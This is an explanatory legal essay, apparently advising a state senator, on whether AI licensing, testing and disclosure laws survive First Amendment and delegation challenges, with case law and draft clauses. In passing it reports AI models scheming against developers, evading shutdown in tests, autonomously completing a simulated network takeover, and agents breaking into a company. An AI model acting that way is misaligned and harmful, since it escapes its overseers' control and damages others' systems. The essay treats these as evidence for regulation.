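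Courts are more likely to uphold licensing systems that tightly limit the officials who run them. Ronald Freedman, who ran a theater in Baltimore, showed a film without first submitting it to Maryland's board of censors. The state conceded that the board would have approved the film, but convicted him anyway. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction. Maryland had set no deadline for the board, and an exhibitor who lost there had to go to court and prove the board wrong. The Court held that a censor must, within a short, fixed time, either issue the license or go to court, where the censor must prove that the film is unprotected and the judge must rule promptly.

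*City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer Publishing Co.* (1988) concerned an Ohio city that required annual permits for newspaper boxes on public property and gave its mayor discretion to add any terms he considered necessary and reasonable. The Cleveland *Plain Dealer* sued without applying for a permit. The Court allowed this facial challenge, 4 to 3, because a newspaper that needs the mayor's permission every year may soften its coverage of him without anyone being able to prove it. The Court contrasted newspaper box permits with building permits, which officials can rarely use to censor anyone.

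A state would compare its license for AI models to a building permit. A challenger would answer that the models generate text and that developers must return to the same officials with every new model. The challenger has the better argument if the officials have wide discretion, and under *Lakewood* it could sue before the agency refused any release.

In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Court was more lenient toward permit rules that don't depend on the content of speech. Chicago required a permit for park events with more than 50 people, and a group that wanted to legalize marijuana challenged the requirement. The park district had 14 days to decide, could extend that by another 14, and could refuse only for reasons listed in its ordinance. The Court unanimously upheld the system and ruled that *Freedman*'s special procedures didn't apply. It still required standards clear enough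 to guide officials and let a judge check their decisions.

### Drafting an approval clause

The most natural wording for an approval rule fails under all three cases:

> No developer may release a covered model unless the agency finds that release is in the public interest.

This version has no deadline, lets officials refuse for almost any reason, and leaves the developer to find its own way to court. The senator can do much better:

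> (a) A developer shall give the agency its test results at least 30 days before releasing a covered model.
>
> (b) The agency may block the release only by suing within those 30 days and proving that, in tests, the model broke into secured computer systems without human direction and that the developer has no effective safeguard against this.
>
> (c) The developer may release the model if the agency does not sue in time, or if the court has not ruled for the agency within 60 days after the suit begins.
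>
> (d) The agency may not consider the subject matter or opinions in a model's answers.

Under this clause, the agency's silence counts as permission, and the agency has to go to court and prove its case. Because the test concerns what a model does to computers, the state can argue that the lenient rule in *Thomas* applies. Even if a judge disagrees, the clause already contains most of what *Freedman* requires.

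Challengers are most likely to attack the deadlines. The agency has 30 days to sue and the judge has 60 to decide, so a release could be delayed by up to 90 days. In *United States v. Thirty-Seven Photographs* (1971), the Supreme Court upheld a customs law on obscene pictures by reading it to require the government to start a case within 14 days and the trial court to decide it within 60. The senator's deadline for the agency to sue is about twice as long. She can defend it by pointing out that judging a model takes longer than looking at a photograph, and that a developer can file while it finishes its own tests.

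The safeguards also weaken the law. Thirty days is enough to read a company's results but perhaps not to reproduce them, and a slow court would allow a dangerous model to be released. The clause leaves out a model that explains how to grow a pathogen. The senator could add that danger to subsection (b), but the agency would then be judging answers by their subject. *Freedman*'s procedures wouldn't make that addition constitutional. They protect lawful films from the mistakes of a censor looking for obscenity, which a state may ban, and they don't let the state ban anything more.

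### Could a license for AI models survive?

Mark and Scher think that courts would probably allow approval regulation even if the First Amendment protects models. They argue that safety tests look for conduct, such as a model scheming against its developer, and contrast this with DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that declines to discuss the Tiananmen Square protests. They accept that a court might well treat tests of written answers as content-based, in which case the government would need to pass strict scrutiny. To show that the rule covers only severe risks, they suggest basing the tests on the industry's own plans, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. They also rely on *Holder*, the terrorism case, because the Court there didn't demand proof of an imminent attack.

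Their best support comes from cases about what software does. In *CFTC v. Vartuli* (2000), the Second Circuit upheld a registration requirement for a company selling a program that told customers when to trade currency futures. Customers were supposed to follow the instructions without weighing them. That reasoning applies well to an AI agent that runs commands on a computer, but poorly to a chatbot, because people read a chatbot's answers and decide what to think of them.

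The weakest point is the burden of proof. The agencies that Mark and Scher hold up as examples make companies show that their products are safe, so a new drug stays off the market if nobody knows whether it is dangerous. But Mark and Scher also say the First Amendment requires the government to justify any refusal. Unlike a drug regulator, an agency with that burden would have to allow an AI model's release when the evidence was unclear, as it often will be for new models.

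*Holder* is also less helpful than they suggest. A state could not easily claim the deference that decided the case, and the law covered support coordinated with known terrorist groups, whereas a developer that releases a chatbot to the public isn't coordinating with anyone. A license based on what models do has a reasonable chance of surviving, especially if Congress enacts it. Licensing would probably fail if it depended on what models tell people, except perhaps in a narrow category such as help with weapons of mass destruction.

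### Three limits on federal agencies

Suppose that Congress, instead of a state, passed the one-sentence bill. The agency's first attempt to block a model would run into the major questions doctrine. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court rejected a plan by the Environmental Protection Agency to shift electricity production away from coal. It held that an agency needs clear authorization from Congress before it decides a question of great economic or political importance. Mark and Scher have no doubt that approving AI models would qualify, since private investment in AI passed $100 billion in 2024. A general instruction to protect the public wouldn't be clear enough, so Congress would have to write out the power:

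> The agency may by rule require developers to obtain approval before releasing a covered model.

For 40 years, federal courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended that practice and told judges to decide the meaning for themselves. But the Court also recognized that Congress may openly leave a term for an agency to define. A federal drafter who wants the agency to decide what counts as a "secured computer system" should therefore expressly assign it that task in the statute.

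*FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) was more favorable to delegation. Congress had let the Federal Communications Commission collect money from telephone companies to subsidize service for schools, rural areas and poor households. The challengers argued that Congress had given away its lawmaking power. The Supreme Court disagreed 6 to 3 because Congress had set the program's general policy and the limits of the agency's authority. The Court also allowed the commission to have a private company estimate how much money the program needed, because the commission kept the final decision.

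A president can't easily avoid these limits by acting without Congress. President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI relied partly on the Defense Production Act. Mark and Scher argue that the act exists to secure supplies for national defense and doesn't authorize the government to restrict model releases. Nobody tested this argument in court before President Trump revoked the order.

None of the three rulings binds the senator's state, because *Loper Bright* interprets the statute that governs federal agencies, the major questions doctrine interprets laws that Congress wrote, and *Consumers' Research* concerns the powers that the Constitution gives Congress. But states have their own limits on what agencies can decide, some of them strict. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), New York's highest court struck down a health agency's rules on indoor smoking because the agency had made policy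 choices that the legislature had debated and failed to settle.

| Limit | Federal agency | State agency |
|---|---|---|
| Prior restraint and licensing cases | Applies | Applies |
| Rule against vague laws | Applies | Applies |
| Major questions doctrine | Applies | Doesn't apply, but some state courts have similar rules |
| *Loper Bright* | Applies | Doesn't apply; each state decides how far its courts defer |
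| *Consumers' Research* | Applies | Doesn't apply; state constitutions set their own limits |

Rulemaking can also be slow. By Mark and Scher's account, a major federal rule can spend 90 days in White House review, 30 to 180 days in public comment, and 90 days in a second review. That totals 210 to 360 days, not counting the time the agency needs to write the rule. Congress can shorten the process by setting a deadline or waiving some of the steps.

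### Colorado's long wait for its own rules

Colorado's experience shows how delegation can delay a law before any judge rules on its validity. In May 2024 Governor Jared Polis signed Senate Bill 24-205, which required companies to use reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, meaning unfair treatment of protected groups, when AI influences decisions about matters such as jobs and loans. It wasn't a catastrophic-risk law. Only the attorney general could enforce it, and the attorney general could write rules to fill in the details.

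Polis expressed reservations as he signed the law. Attorney General Phil Weiser called it "really problematic" in August 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *State AG Warns Colorado AI Bill Could Drive Innovation Out of State* (2025). The legislature later postponed the law's start from February to June 30, 2026.

On April 9, 2026, xAI sued Weiser. Its complaint quoted Polis's reservations approvingly, according to KUNC's *Elon Musk's xAI sues Colorado over AI consumer protection law* (2026). According to Baker Botts' *xAI Sues To Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date* (2026), xAI argued that Colorado was violating its speech rights by making it change the training and answers of its chatbot, Grok, to fit the state's positions on contested subjects, and by forcing it to make disclosures. It also argued that the law was unconstitutionally vague, partly because the legislature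 had left key terms for the attorney general to define. A short statute can therefore be easier to challenge as vague, even if it contains less to challenge as a speech restriction.

The Justice Department joined the suit on April 24. President Trump's December 2025 executive order, which threatened states' broadband money, had also told the department to create an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws. National Law Review describes the intervention as the first federal move against a state AI law under that order, but Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026) note in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* that the department's announcement didn't mention the Task Force.

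The department's own claims were about equal protection, not speech. It argued that the law violated this constitutional guarantee by pushing companies to adjust results by race and sex and by exempting efforts to increase diversity. Equal protection was also the legal basis for its joining the case. In the docket published by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, the judge explained that the Civil Rights Act of 1964 lets the federal government join equal-protection suits that its attorney general certifies as important. A law on weapons and cyberattacks that doesn't mention protected groups wouldn't give the department this right to join, although it could still sue on its own or support a company's arguments.

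That same day the parties agreed to put the case on hold, and a magistrate judge approved the agreement three days later. Under the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026), xAI must ask for a preliminary injunction within 28 days after Colorado adopts its final rules. The attorney general may not start any enforcement or investigation until 14 days after the court rules on that request, and he can't later pursue violations from that period. The order covers any replacement law passed in the same session, and its protection isn't limited to xAI.

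On May 14, Polis signed the replacement, Senate Bill 26-189. Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) lists the requirements it removed, including the duty of reasonable care, the annual impact assessments and the duty to report problems to the attorney general. From January 1, 2027, developers must give business customers documents about a system's purpose, training data and limits. Companies that use the system must tell people when it influences an important decision and, after a bad outcome, offer human review where commercially reasonable.

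EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* says the change may make some or all of xAI's claims moot, leaving the court nothing to decide on them. The claim that Colorado was rewriting Grok's answers now looks weakest, because the duty it challenged is gone. The new documents are still compelled speech, but they describe a product to its buyers.

The attorney general's office then proposed rules in August and revised them in October. At a hearing on October 26, people were still arguing about when a system "materially influences" a decision, which determines whether the law applies, according to Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026). In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that parts of the draft went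 beyond the statute and that companies would see the final version only shortly before January 1. The office had promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw replied that such a promise doesn't bind anyone later.

Colorado adopted the rules in November. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) counts xAI's 28 days to file from that adoption, so the deadline should fall in December, but cautions that xAI may not file. The order doesn't provide for that. Read literally, it would keep blocking the attorney general until the court ruled on a request that nobody had made, so he would probably have to ask the judge to end the order. Private citizens can't sue under the law, as National Law Review's *Colorado's Revamped AI Law Charts a New Course* notes, so nobody can enforce it in the meantime.

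xAI got this pause without winning a single argument. Weiser had reasons to agree, since the legislature was about to rewrite the law and a fight over the old version would have wasted money. But the official who wrote the rules was also the one who decided whether to defend the statute, and the agreement tied enforcement to his own rulemaking. The senator can make her core duties independent of any rules:

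> Sections 1 through 6 take effect on January 1 whether or not the agency has adopted rules. Until the agency adopts rules, a developer complies with this act by following the definitions in section 1.

This approach forces the legislature to define its main terms, which also addresses the vagueness claim. But it can't stop an attorney general from agreeing to a pause, and the legislature's definitions may be worse than an expert agency's.

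### New York's office and California's private assessors

New York's RAISE Act gives oversight of frontier developers to an office in the Department of Financial Services, which also regulates banks and insurers. The office handles the developers' disclosure statements, and its staff will learn about the industry over time. The law gives it no power to approve or refuse a model, so *Freedman* and *Lakewood* don't threaten its basic design. Its rules could still raise First Amendment problems if they specified which dangers companies must discuss in their frameworks, because the state would then be shaping compelled speech. *Boreali* also makes it risky for the office to restore by rule anything the legislature dropped from the act.

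California has turned to private assessors with Senate Bill 813 (SB 813), which changed a great deal before it passed. The version described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) would have protected companies from civil suits over harm caused by a model if a private body chosen by the attorney general had certified the model. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) argues for a similar arrangement, in which several private bodies would compete to certify developers, because he thinks a central government regulator would adapt too slowly. Developers that opted in would be protected from suits over their customers' misuse. Ball was a fellow at Fathom, which sponsored the bill.

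As of January 2026, the bill would have created a state commission on AI standards and safety, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). The law Governor Newsom signed on September 9, 2026, is milder. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, describes it as a voluntary framework under the Government Operations Agency. It establishes independent verification organizations to assess AI systems and sets requirements for the organizations' expertise, methods and independence. The office doesn't list protection from lawsuits among the law's features.

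Assembly Bill 1405 (AB 1405) became law the same day. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) lists its subject as the registration of AI auditors. The 2025 version would have required auditors to enroll with the Government Operations Agency and meet minimum standards, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). An earlier text analyzed by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee covered only audits required by state statute. A law of that scope would add little for frontier models, because SB 53 doesn't require an audit.

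| | New York's RAISE office | SB 813 | AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does the checking | State employees | Private verification organizations | Private auditors |
| Must developers take part? | Yes, if they are large frontier developers | No | The law concerns auditors |
| Likeliest speech problem | Rules that dictate what a framework discusses | Excluding an organization for its views on AI | Removing an auditor over an unwelcome report |

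A voluntary assessment is easy to defend because a developer that dislikes an assessor's view of acceptable answers can decline it. If a legislature made a private certificate a condition of release, the assessor's refusal would become a prior restraint, and the state couldn't avoid *Freedman*'s requirements by arguing that a private body had made the decision. In *Engdahl v. City of Kenosha* (1970), a federal court in Wisconsin blocked a similar arrangement, an ordinance that relied on the film industry's ratings to keep minors out of theaters, partly because city officials didn't know what standards the industry applied.

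Registering auditors raises a milder version of the same concern. An audit report is speech, and *Chiles* makes it harder for a state to treat what professionals say as mere conduct. Requirements about expertise and financial independence should be safe, but officials shouldn't be able to strike an auditor from the register because a report embarrassed them. *Consumers' Research* doesn't bind California, but the arrangement it approved, in which a private body advises and a public agency decides, is a sensible one for a state to copy:

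> The agency shall publish its standards for assessors. It may not refuse or cancel an assessor's registration because of the assessor's opinions or findings. An assessor's report does not by itself prohibit the release of a model.

The last sentence keeps the assessor from becoming a censor, but it also lets a developer release a model even if the assessor found a serious danger in it.

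## Building the legislative record

Whether a duty appears in a statute or in an agency rule, the state will have to defend it with evidence. Much of that evidence comes from the legislative record, which includes hearing testimony, studies, committee reports and the findings that many bills state in their opening section. The senator's first draft of her findings is one sentence:

> The Legislature finds that artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe.

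A court would want to know what supports that prediction, how the bill's duties would make a catastrophe less likely, and why a measure that restricted less speech wouldn't be enough. How much proof the court requires depends on the level of scrutiny.

| Test | Harm | Link between the law and the harm | Milder measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | An actual problem, serious enough to be compelling | A direct causal link; doubt counts against the state | Proof that nothing less restrictive would work as well |
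| Intermediate scrutiny, including Central Hudson | A real harm, not a conjecture | Reasonable inferences from substantial evidence | Proof that the law doesn't burden much more speech than necessary |
| Zauderer review | More than a hypothetical problem | A reasonable connection | Proof that the disclosure isn't unduly burdensome |
| Rational basis | A reasonable guess | A reasonable guess | Nothing |

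### How Congress won on a fuller record

The law requiring cable companies to carry local broadcast stations reached the U.S. Supreme Court twice. In *Turner Broadcasting System, Inc. v. FCC* (1994), or *Turner I*, the justices decided that intermediate scrutiny applied but did not uphold the law. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for four justices on this point, said the government must show that the harms are "real, not merely conjectural" and that the law will reduce them directly and materially. The government had not yet shown that local broadcasting was in genuine danger or that the law didn't restrict too much speech, so the case went back to the trial court.

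The parties spent 18 months adding tens of thousands of pages to a record that already included three years of congressional hearings. In 1997 the Court upheld the law, 5 to 4, in *Turner II* (reprinted by FindLaw). By the time Congress acted, cable systems had dropped 1,261 stations for at least a year. In a memo, one company told its local systems to launch an affiliated channel, and to free up a slot if none was open.

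The record also contained good evidence for the cable companies. Only 31 stations had gone off the air in the years without such a rule, one of them because of a tornado, and 263 new ones had opened. The majority asked whether Congress's conclusion was reasonable and rested on substantial evidence, not whether it was right, and said Congress may act before the whole harm occurs.

Evidence about the law's burden mattered too. Almost 95 percent of cable systems had not had to drop any programming. The trial court had also found alternatives less effective than the law, including subsidies for broadcasters and a switch that let viewers change between cable and an antenna.

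The senator can collect the same kind of evidence. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, so her committee can ask developers whether it has delayed a release or changed a model's answers, and how much compliance has cost. If the effects and costs have been small, that evidence helps her defend similar duties.

### How California lost on weak evidence

A 2005 California law banned the sale or rental of violent video games to minors, with fines of up to $1,000. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the law 7 to 2 in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), with five justices applying strict scrutiny. California admitted that it couldn't show a direct causal link between the games and harm to children, and asked the Court to defer to the legislature's prediction, as in *Turner*. Justice Antonin Scalia refused because the cable law in *Turner* was content-neutral and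 California's law was not. He wrote that under strict scrutiny the state bears the risk of uncertainty, so "ambiguous proof will not suffice".

Most of California's studies showed correlation, and the effects were tiny. In one, children who had just played a violent game were more likely to complete "explo_e" as "explode" than as "explore". The state's main researcher had testified in a similar case that television violence had about the same effect, and that Bugs Bunny cartoons did too. California hadn't restricted cartoons, which made the Court doubt that the state was pursuing the interest it claimed.

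In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*, the Supreme Court found that the video game industry's voluntary ratings already did much to keep children from buying violent games. About 20 percent of children under 17 could still buy games rated for older players, but Justice Scalia wrote for the Court that a state has no compelling interest in eliminating each remaining percentage point of those sales.

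AI developers would adapt each of these arguments. They would ask whether a search engine helps an attacker as much as a chatbot does, and why the state left search engines alone. They would point out that companies wrote safety frameworks before any law required them. The senator could answer with Justice Samuel Alito's separate opinion in the case, which warned judges against hastily dismissing legislators' judgments about new technology, but only Chief Justice John Roberts joined it.

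### Deference on national security

The Supreme Court has accepted much thinner evidence when Congress and the president act on national security. In *Holder*, the terrorism case, the government had no study showing that lessons in peaceful dispute resolution lead to attacks. The Court relied on a congressional finding that terrorist groups are so tainted by crime that any contribution helps them, and on a State Department official's sworn statement. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the government often has to act on informed judgment on national security and can't be expected to prove every link first. He also wrote that deference doesn't mean judges give up their role.

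*TikTok v. Garland* used intermediate scrutiny, so *Turner*'s lenient standard also applied. TikTok argued that China was unlikely to force the company to hand over Americans' data because China had better ways to spy. The Court pointed to China's long effort to collect such data and thought the government could reasonably infer that China might use TikTok for this purpose, even if it never had.

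Congress could claim both kinds of deference for an AI law, at least for duties about foreign theft of model weights. A state can't easily claim the kind used in *Holder*, because it conducts no foreign policy and has no intelligence agencies. It could quote federal assessments of the danger, but a court would treat these as ordinary evidence. The current administration might also tell the court that it disagrees with the state.

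Whether state legislatures get *Turner* deference is less clear. In *Turner II*, the Court deferred to Congress partly because the Constitution gives Congress the job of weighing conflicting evidence. In *Brown*, though, the Court denied California that deference because of the kind of law it had passed, not because it was a state. In *Nixon v. Shrink Missouri Government PAC* (2000), the Court upheld a state's limits on campaign contributions based on a state senator's sworn statement, newspaper reports and similar material. It explained that new or implausible justifications require more proof.

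In *McCullen v. Coakley* (2014), the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law that kept most people at least 35 feet from the entrances to abortion clinics. Although the Court applied only intermediate scrutiny, the law failed because the state hadn't seriously tried milder tools, such as prosecuting people who blocked the doors. A state should expect some deference on whether a danger exists, but very little on whether it had to restrict speech to deal with it.

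### What Hawaii left out

Hawaii's 2024 law on political deepfakes made it a crime, during election season, to recklessly distribute certain realistic digital media showing people saying or doing things they hadn't. The law covered material that could harm a candidate or change votes. The satirical website The Babylon Bee sued, together with Dawn O'Brien, who wanted to post AI images of the governor. In *The Babylon Bee, LLC v. Lopez*, the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii applied strict scrutiny and struck down the law on January 30, 2026.

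Hawaii largely succeeded in showing harm. Its legislature didn't appear to have considered examples of deepfakes affecting elections, but the judge accepted studies that the state's experts described in court and found a compelling interest in protecting elections. She rejected only one claim in the findings, that deepfakes lead to election-related violence, noting that the studies before her did not explicitly support it.

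The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii ruled against the state on less restrictive measures, finding no sign that the legislature had considered any. Hawaii's own expert agreed that teaching media literacy would help people spot deepfakes, and objected mainly that it would take more resources than a ban. The judge responded that a state may not sacrifice speech for efficiency. The plaintiffs also argued that existing laws on election fraud and defamation covered part of the problem. Hawaii offered no evidence that those laws fell short, and it had conceded elsewhere that much of what the new law restricted was already defamation.

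Experts can fill a gap about harm after the law has passed. It's much harder to explain in court why a legislature ignored existing law, so the senator should address it in the bill:

Existing laws punish people who make biological weapons or break into computers, but they do not require a developer to test a model before releasing it or to protect its weights from theft.

Her staff would have to check both sentences against state and federal law. This finding supports testing and security duties well, but it gives much less support to a rule requiring models to refuse certain questions, because a company could argue that the laws against attackers already cover anyone who misuses the answers.

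### When the record helps the other side

Challengers search the same record for a motive to control speech. Before the California Senate voted on AB 2013, the training-data disclosure law, its staff prepared a floor analysis, which summarizes a bill and the arguments on each side. The analysis included a warning from the California Labor Federation, which supported the bill, about "data riddled with implicit and explicit biases". In its suit, xAI quoted this as proof that California wanted to change the views xAI's models express, a motive that would make the law viewpoint-based.

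Judge Bernal gave the statement little weight. In the excerpt published by The Volokh Conspiracy, he noted that it came from an outside group and that the words came from neither a legislator nor the bill. Sokhansanj and Arnold point out that he also saw no duty in the law to report on bias.

In *O'Brien*, the 1968 draft-card case, the Court declined to strike down a law based on what a few members of Congress had said about it, since other members may have voted for different reasons.

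The rule does not protect a law when the legislature states the bad motive itself. In *Sorrell*, Vermont's legislature had found that drug marketing often conflicted with the state's goals, and the Supreme Court used the findings as evidence that the state was targeting a message it disliked. In the TikTok case, Congress was concerned about China's access to data and also about its possible influence over what users saw, which is a concern about content. The law survived partly because the committee report dealt overwhelmingly with data, which convinced the Court that Congress would have passed it over the data concern alone.

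The senator can put her purpose in the bill and have staff attribute every supporter's argument by name:

> The purpose of this act is to prevent mass-casualty attacks and the theft of dangerous models. The Legislature does not seek to change the opinions that any model expresses.

A sentence like this carries little weight if a duty elsewhere in the bill contradicts it. It is also less believable if a sponsor announces at a press conference that the bill will stop chatbots from spreading dangerous ideas.

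### A sample record from 2026

A state doesn't have to do its own research. In *City of Renton v. Playtime Theatres* (1986), a zoning case, the Supreme Court let a small city rely on what Seattle had learned about adult theaters, as long as the evidence was relevant to its own problem. The senator can therefore use international and British sources.

A drafter could start with the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which a large group of experts led by computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wrote with the backing of many governments. It describes developers adding safeguards to new models because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make weapons. The report is good evidence that the concern is serious and widely shared. But it summarizes other people's work and acknowledges gaps in the evidence, and "couldn't rule out" is the kind of uncertainty that counted against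 California in *Brown*.

Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, come closer to proving a cause. AISI built a simulated company network that took 32 steps to take over, a job it estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts. The model carried out the attack itself, without a human following its advice, so the result measures conduct. It supports the duty to secure weights and the extra duties triggered by hacking ability. However, the network had no active defenders, so the result doesn't prove that the model could break into a well-protected company.

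System cards, the reports that developers publish about new models, are useful because they come from the companies that might sue. They could help the senator as the cable company's memo helped Congress. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that its Mythos 5 model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", meaning it could make them more capable. Anthropic also judged that the model hadn't crossed the company's threshold for help with novel biological or chemical weapons, so the senator should quote both statements.

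Companies also sometimes classify a model as dangerous before they are sure. In February 2026, OpenAI treated its GPT-5.3-Codex model as having "High" cyber capability as a precaution. A challenger would argue that a precautionary classification doesn't prove the model is dangerous. And if legislatures use these reports against the companies that write them, the companies may put less in them. Actual events, such as the July break-in by OpenAI's agents at the AI company Hugging Face, are more direct evidence that the harms aren't speculative.

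The evidence on biology is the weakest part of the legislative record. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) describes a randomized trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together modeled how to produce a virus from its genetic code. One group could use AI models and the other only the internet. About four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) and five in the internet group (6.6 percent) completed the core tasks.

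That difference is far too small to show that AI made novices worse, and with so few successes the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The AI group did better on most individual tasks. For example, 69 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent of the other group, although the gap fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The trial tested mid-2025 models and people without training, so it provides a legislature little evidence about late-2026 models or an attacker with a biology degree.

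The senator's staff may want to leave the trial out, but the other side will certainly find it. *Turner II* deferred to Congress because Congress had weighed evidence on both sides, and a legislature that skips a randomized trial on the very danger it fears has a hard time claiming the same. Including it also lets the bill explain what the result means:

A 2026 randomized trial did not find that AI models available in mid-2025 helped novices complete a set of laboratory tasks. The trial did not test later models or trained users. Results from one model may not hold for the next, so developers should test each covered model.

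The trial supports a duty to test better than it supports a ban on answers. A state defending a ban under strict scrutiny would have to explain why the trial found no clear effect, but a state defending a testing duty under intermediate scrutiny can argue that testing is the only way to learn whether newer models are different.

This approach has a drawback when the feared event has never happened. No study can show how often a chatbot's answers lead to an engineered pandemic. A judge who insists on evidence of an actual problem might block a rule until after the first disaster. No state has yet persuaded a court to treat a speech restriction on AI the way the Supreme Court treated the law in *Holder*.

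### SB 53's findings

The findings in the first section of California's SB 53 express concern that advanced AI systems could pose catastrophic risks through hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. They cite no test results, but they refer to the work of an expert group that Governor Newsom convened, whose 2025 report discusses evidence in much more detail. A court applying intermediate scrutiny could consider that report along with expert testimony, so the law could probably survive without test results in its findings. The finding on loss of control would be the hardest to support, because most of the evidence comes from laboratory tests and a few contained incidents.

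SB 53's best finding is that major developers already publish safety frameworks, but not all of them report consistently or fully enough to protect the public. This addresses the argument that voluntary measures are enough, which helped defeat the video-game law in *Brown*. Examples would strengthen the finding, such as a company that released a model without publishing its test results. Without them, a challenger could claim that the gap left by voluntary reporting is as small as the one in *Brown*, because SB 53 covers only a handful of large companies.

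SB 53's findings are weaker on who would use the information. They stress the needs of the government and the public and contain little about customers. In the AB 2013 ruling excerpted by The Volokh Conspiracy, Bernal warned that consumer curiosity alone is generally not a substantial interest. California could strengthen the record by asking hospitals, banks and its own agencies whether they have read the published frameworks before buying a model.

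The annual incident summaries that begin in 2027 will also give the state new evidence. In *Turner II*, the Supreme Court relied on evidence gathered after the law had passed, so California could use these summaries to defend the act. Challengers will use them too if they show very few incidents.

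## Limiting the damage when part of a law fails

Even with a good record, the state may lose on one of the duties in its law. Suppose a court holds that the state can't make developers publish summaries of catastrophic risk. The state could then also be unable to enforce the unrelated duty to secure model weights, depending on the kind of challenge the company brought, how the bill is structured, and whom the court's order protects.

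### Facial and as-applied challenges

In an as-applied challenge, the state risks losing only the law's application to the challenger's situation. Kaley Chiles asked only whether Colorado could apply its therapy ban to her conversations, and her victory left the ban on electric shocks in place. A facial challenge puts the whole provision at risk, so the state can lose it over uses that no official has tried or even thought of.

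Outside free-speech cases, facial challenges rarely succeed because the challenger usually has to show that the law has no valid application. Overbreadth challenges under the First Amendment are easier. A court may strike down a law if it has a substantial number of unconstitutional applications relative to its legitimate ones. Courts allow this because such a law can chill speech, and people who stay silent never become defendants, so a court that waited for a prosecution might never hear their case.

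### Counting applications after Moody

In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court made this comparison harder to skip. Florida and Texas had limited how large social media companies could remove or demote posts, and had required them to explain some of those decisions to users. NetChoice, a trade association, challenged both laws on their face. One appeals court ruled mostly for the companies and another ruled for Texas. The Supreme Court threw out both rulings because neither court had looked at everything the laws covered. The arguments had focused on Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage, without considering what the laws meant for direct messages, online marketplaces or payment apps.

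Justice Elena Kagan's opinion describes two steps. The court first works out the law's applications, meaning what it regulates and whose activities it covers. Then it decides which applications violate the First Amendment and weighs them against the rest. The challenger has to identify the law's applications for the court.

The senator's testing duty does fairly well under this method, because only some of its applications involve words.

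| What the developer tests | Free-speech problem |
|---|---|
| Whether the model can break into a simulated company network | Slight, since the test measures conduct |
| Whether the model evades an attempt to shut it down | Slight |
| Whether volunteers do better at laboratory tasks with the model's help | Moderate, since the help consists of words |
| Whether the model's written answers explain how to grow a pathogen | Serious |

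A company probably couldn't get the whole duty struck down, but it could still bring an as-applied challenge over the last row. This is uncertain because the Court in *Moody* didn't say how to weigh applications against each other. A judge could count kinds of tests, covered models or conversations that users would lose, and get a different answer each time. The senator's original ban on weapon instructions is much more vulnerable to being struck down entirely. Almost all of its applications concern an answer, and the main legitimate ones involve users who have already revealed a crime.

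Putting a doubtful speech rule in the same section as several safe conduct rules puts the safe rules at risk. The safe applications might outweigh the doubtful ones, but if a court still found the section overbroad, it could strike down the safe rules too.

### Narrow readings and Hansen

A court can also save a law by reading it narrowly. Helaman Hansen took nearly $2 million from more than 450 immigrants by falsely promising that they could become citizens if American adults adopted them. A jury convicted him under a federal law against encouraging or inducing someone to live in the country illegally. The Ninth Circuit struck down the law as overbroad because it seemed to cover someone who told an immigrant about social services. In *United States v. Hansen* (2023), the Supreme Court reversed, 7 to 2. It gave "encourages or induces" its specialized criminal-law meaning, which covers only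 people who purposely solicit or help with a particular illegal act. Read that way, the law reached very little protected speech. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, objected that the majority had rewritten the statute.

A state can't count on the same rescue. Federal courts may narrow a federal statute, but they generally won't rewrite a state's. A federal judge can ask the state's highest court what a law means, which takes time, or take the words as written. The senator should therefore put the narrow reading in the text, using terms that courts have already defined:

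> "Assist" means to aid and abet, as the criminal law of this state uses that term.

This definition brings in the requirements that made *Taamneh* hard for the victims' families to win, so a developer that merely ignored a warning would probably not count as assisting anyone.

### When every application has the same defect

Reporting duties are unusually open to facial challenges because every company must report the same thing. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), California collected donor lists from nearly all of the roughly 60,000 charities that renewed their registration each year. The state said it needed the lists to investigate fraud, but it had rarely used them for that and could have demanded a list from any charity it suspected. The Supreme Court struck down the requirement on its face, 6 to 3, even though many charities had no objection to filing. It reasoned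 that the demand fit the state's purpose poorly in every case. Justice Sotomayor, dissenting, would have protected only the groups whose donors faced a real threat.

The Ninth Circuit used similar reasoning in *NetChoice v. Bonta*, its 2024 ruling on reports about risks to children. The reports raised the same First Amendment problem for every business that had to write one, so the comparison in *Moody* didn't help the state.

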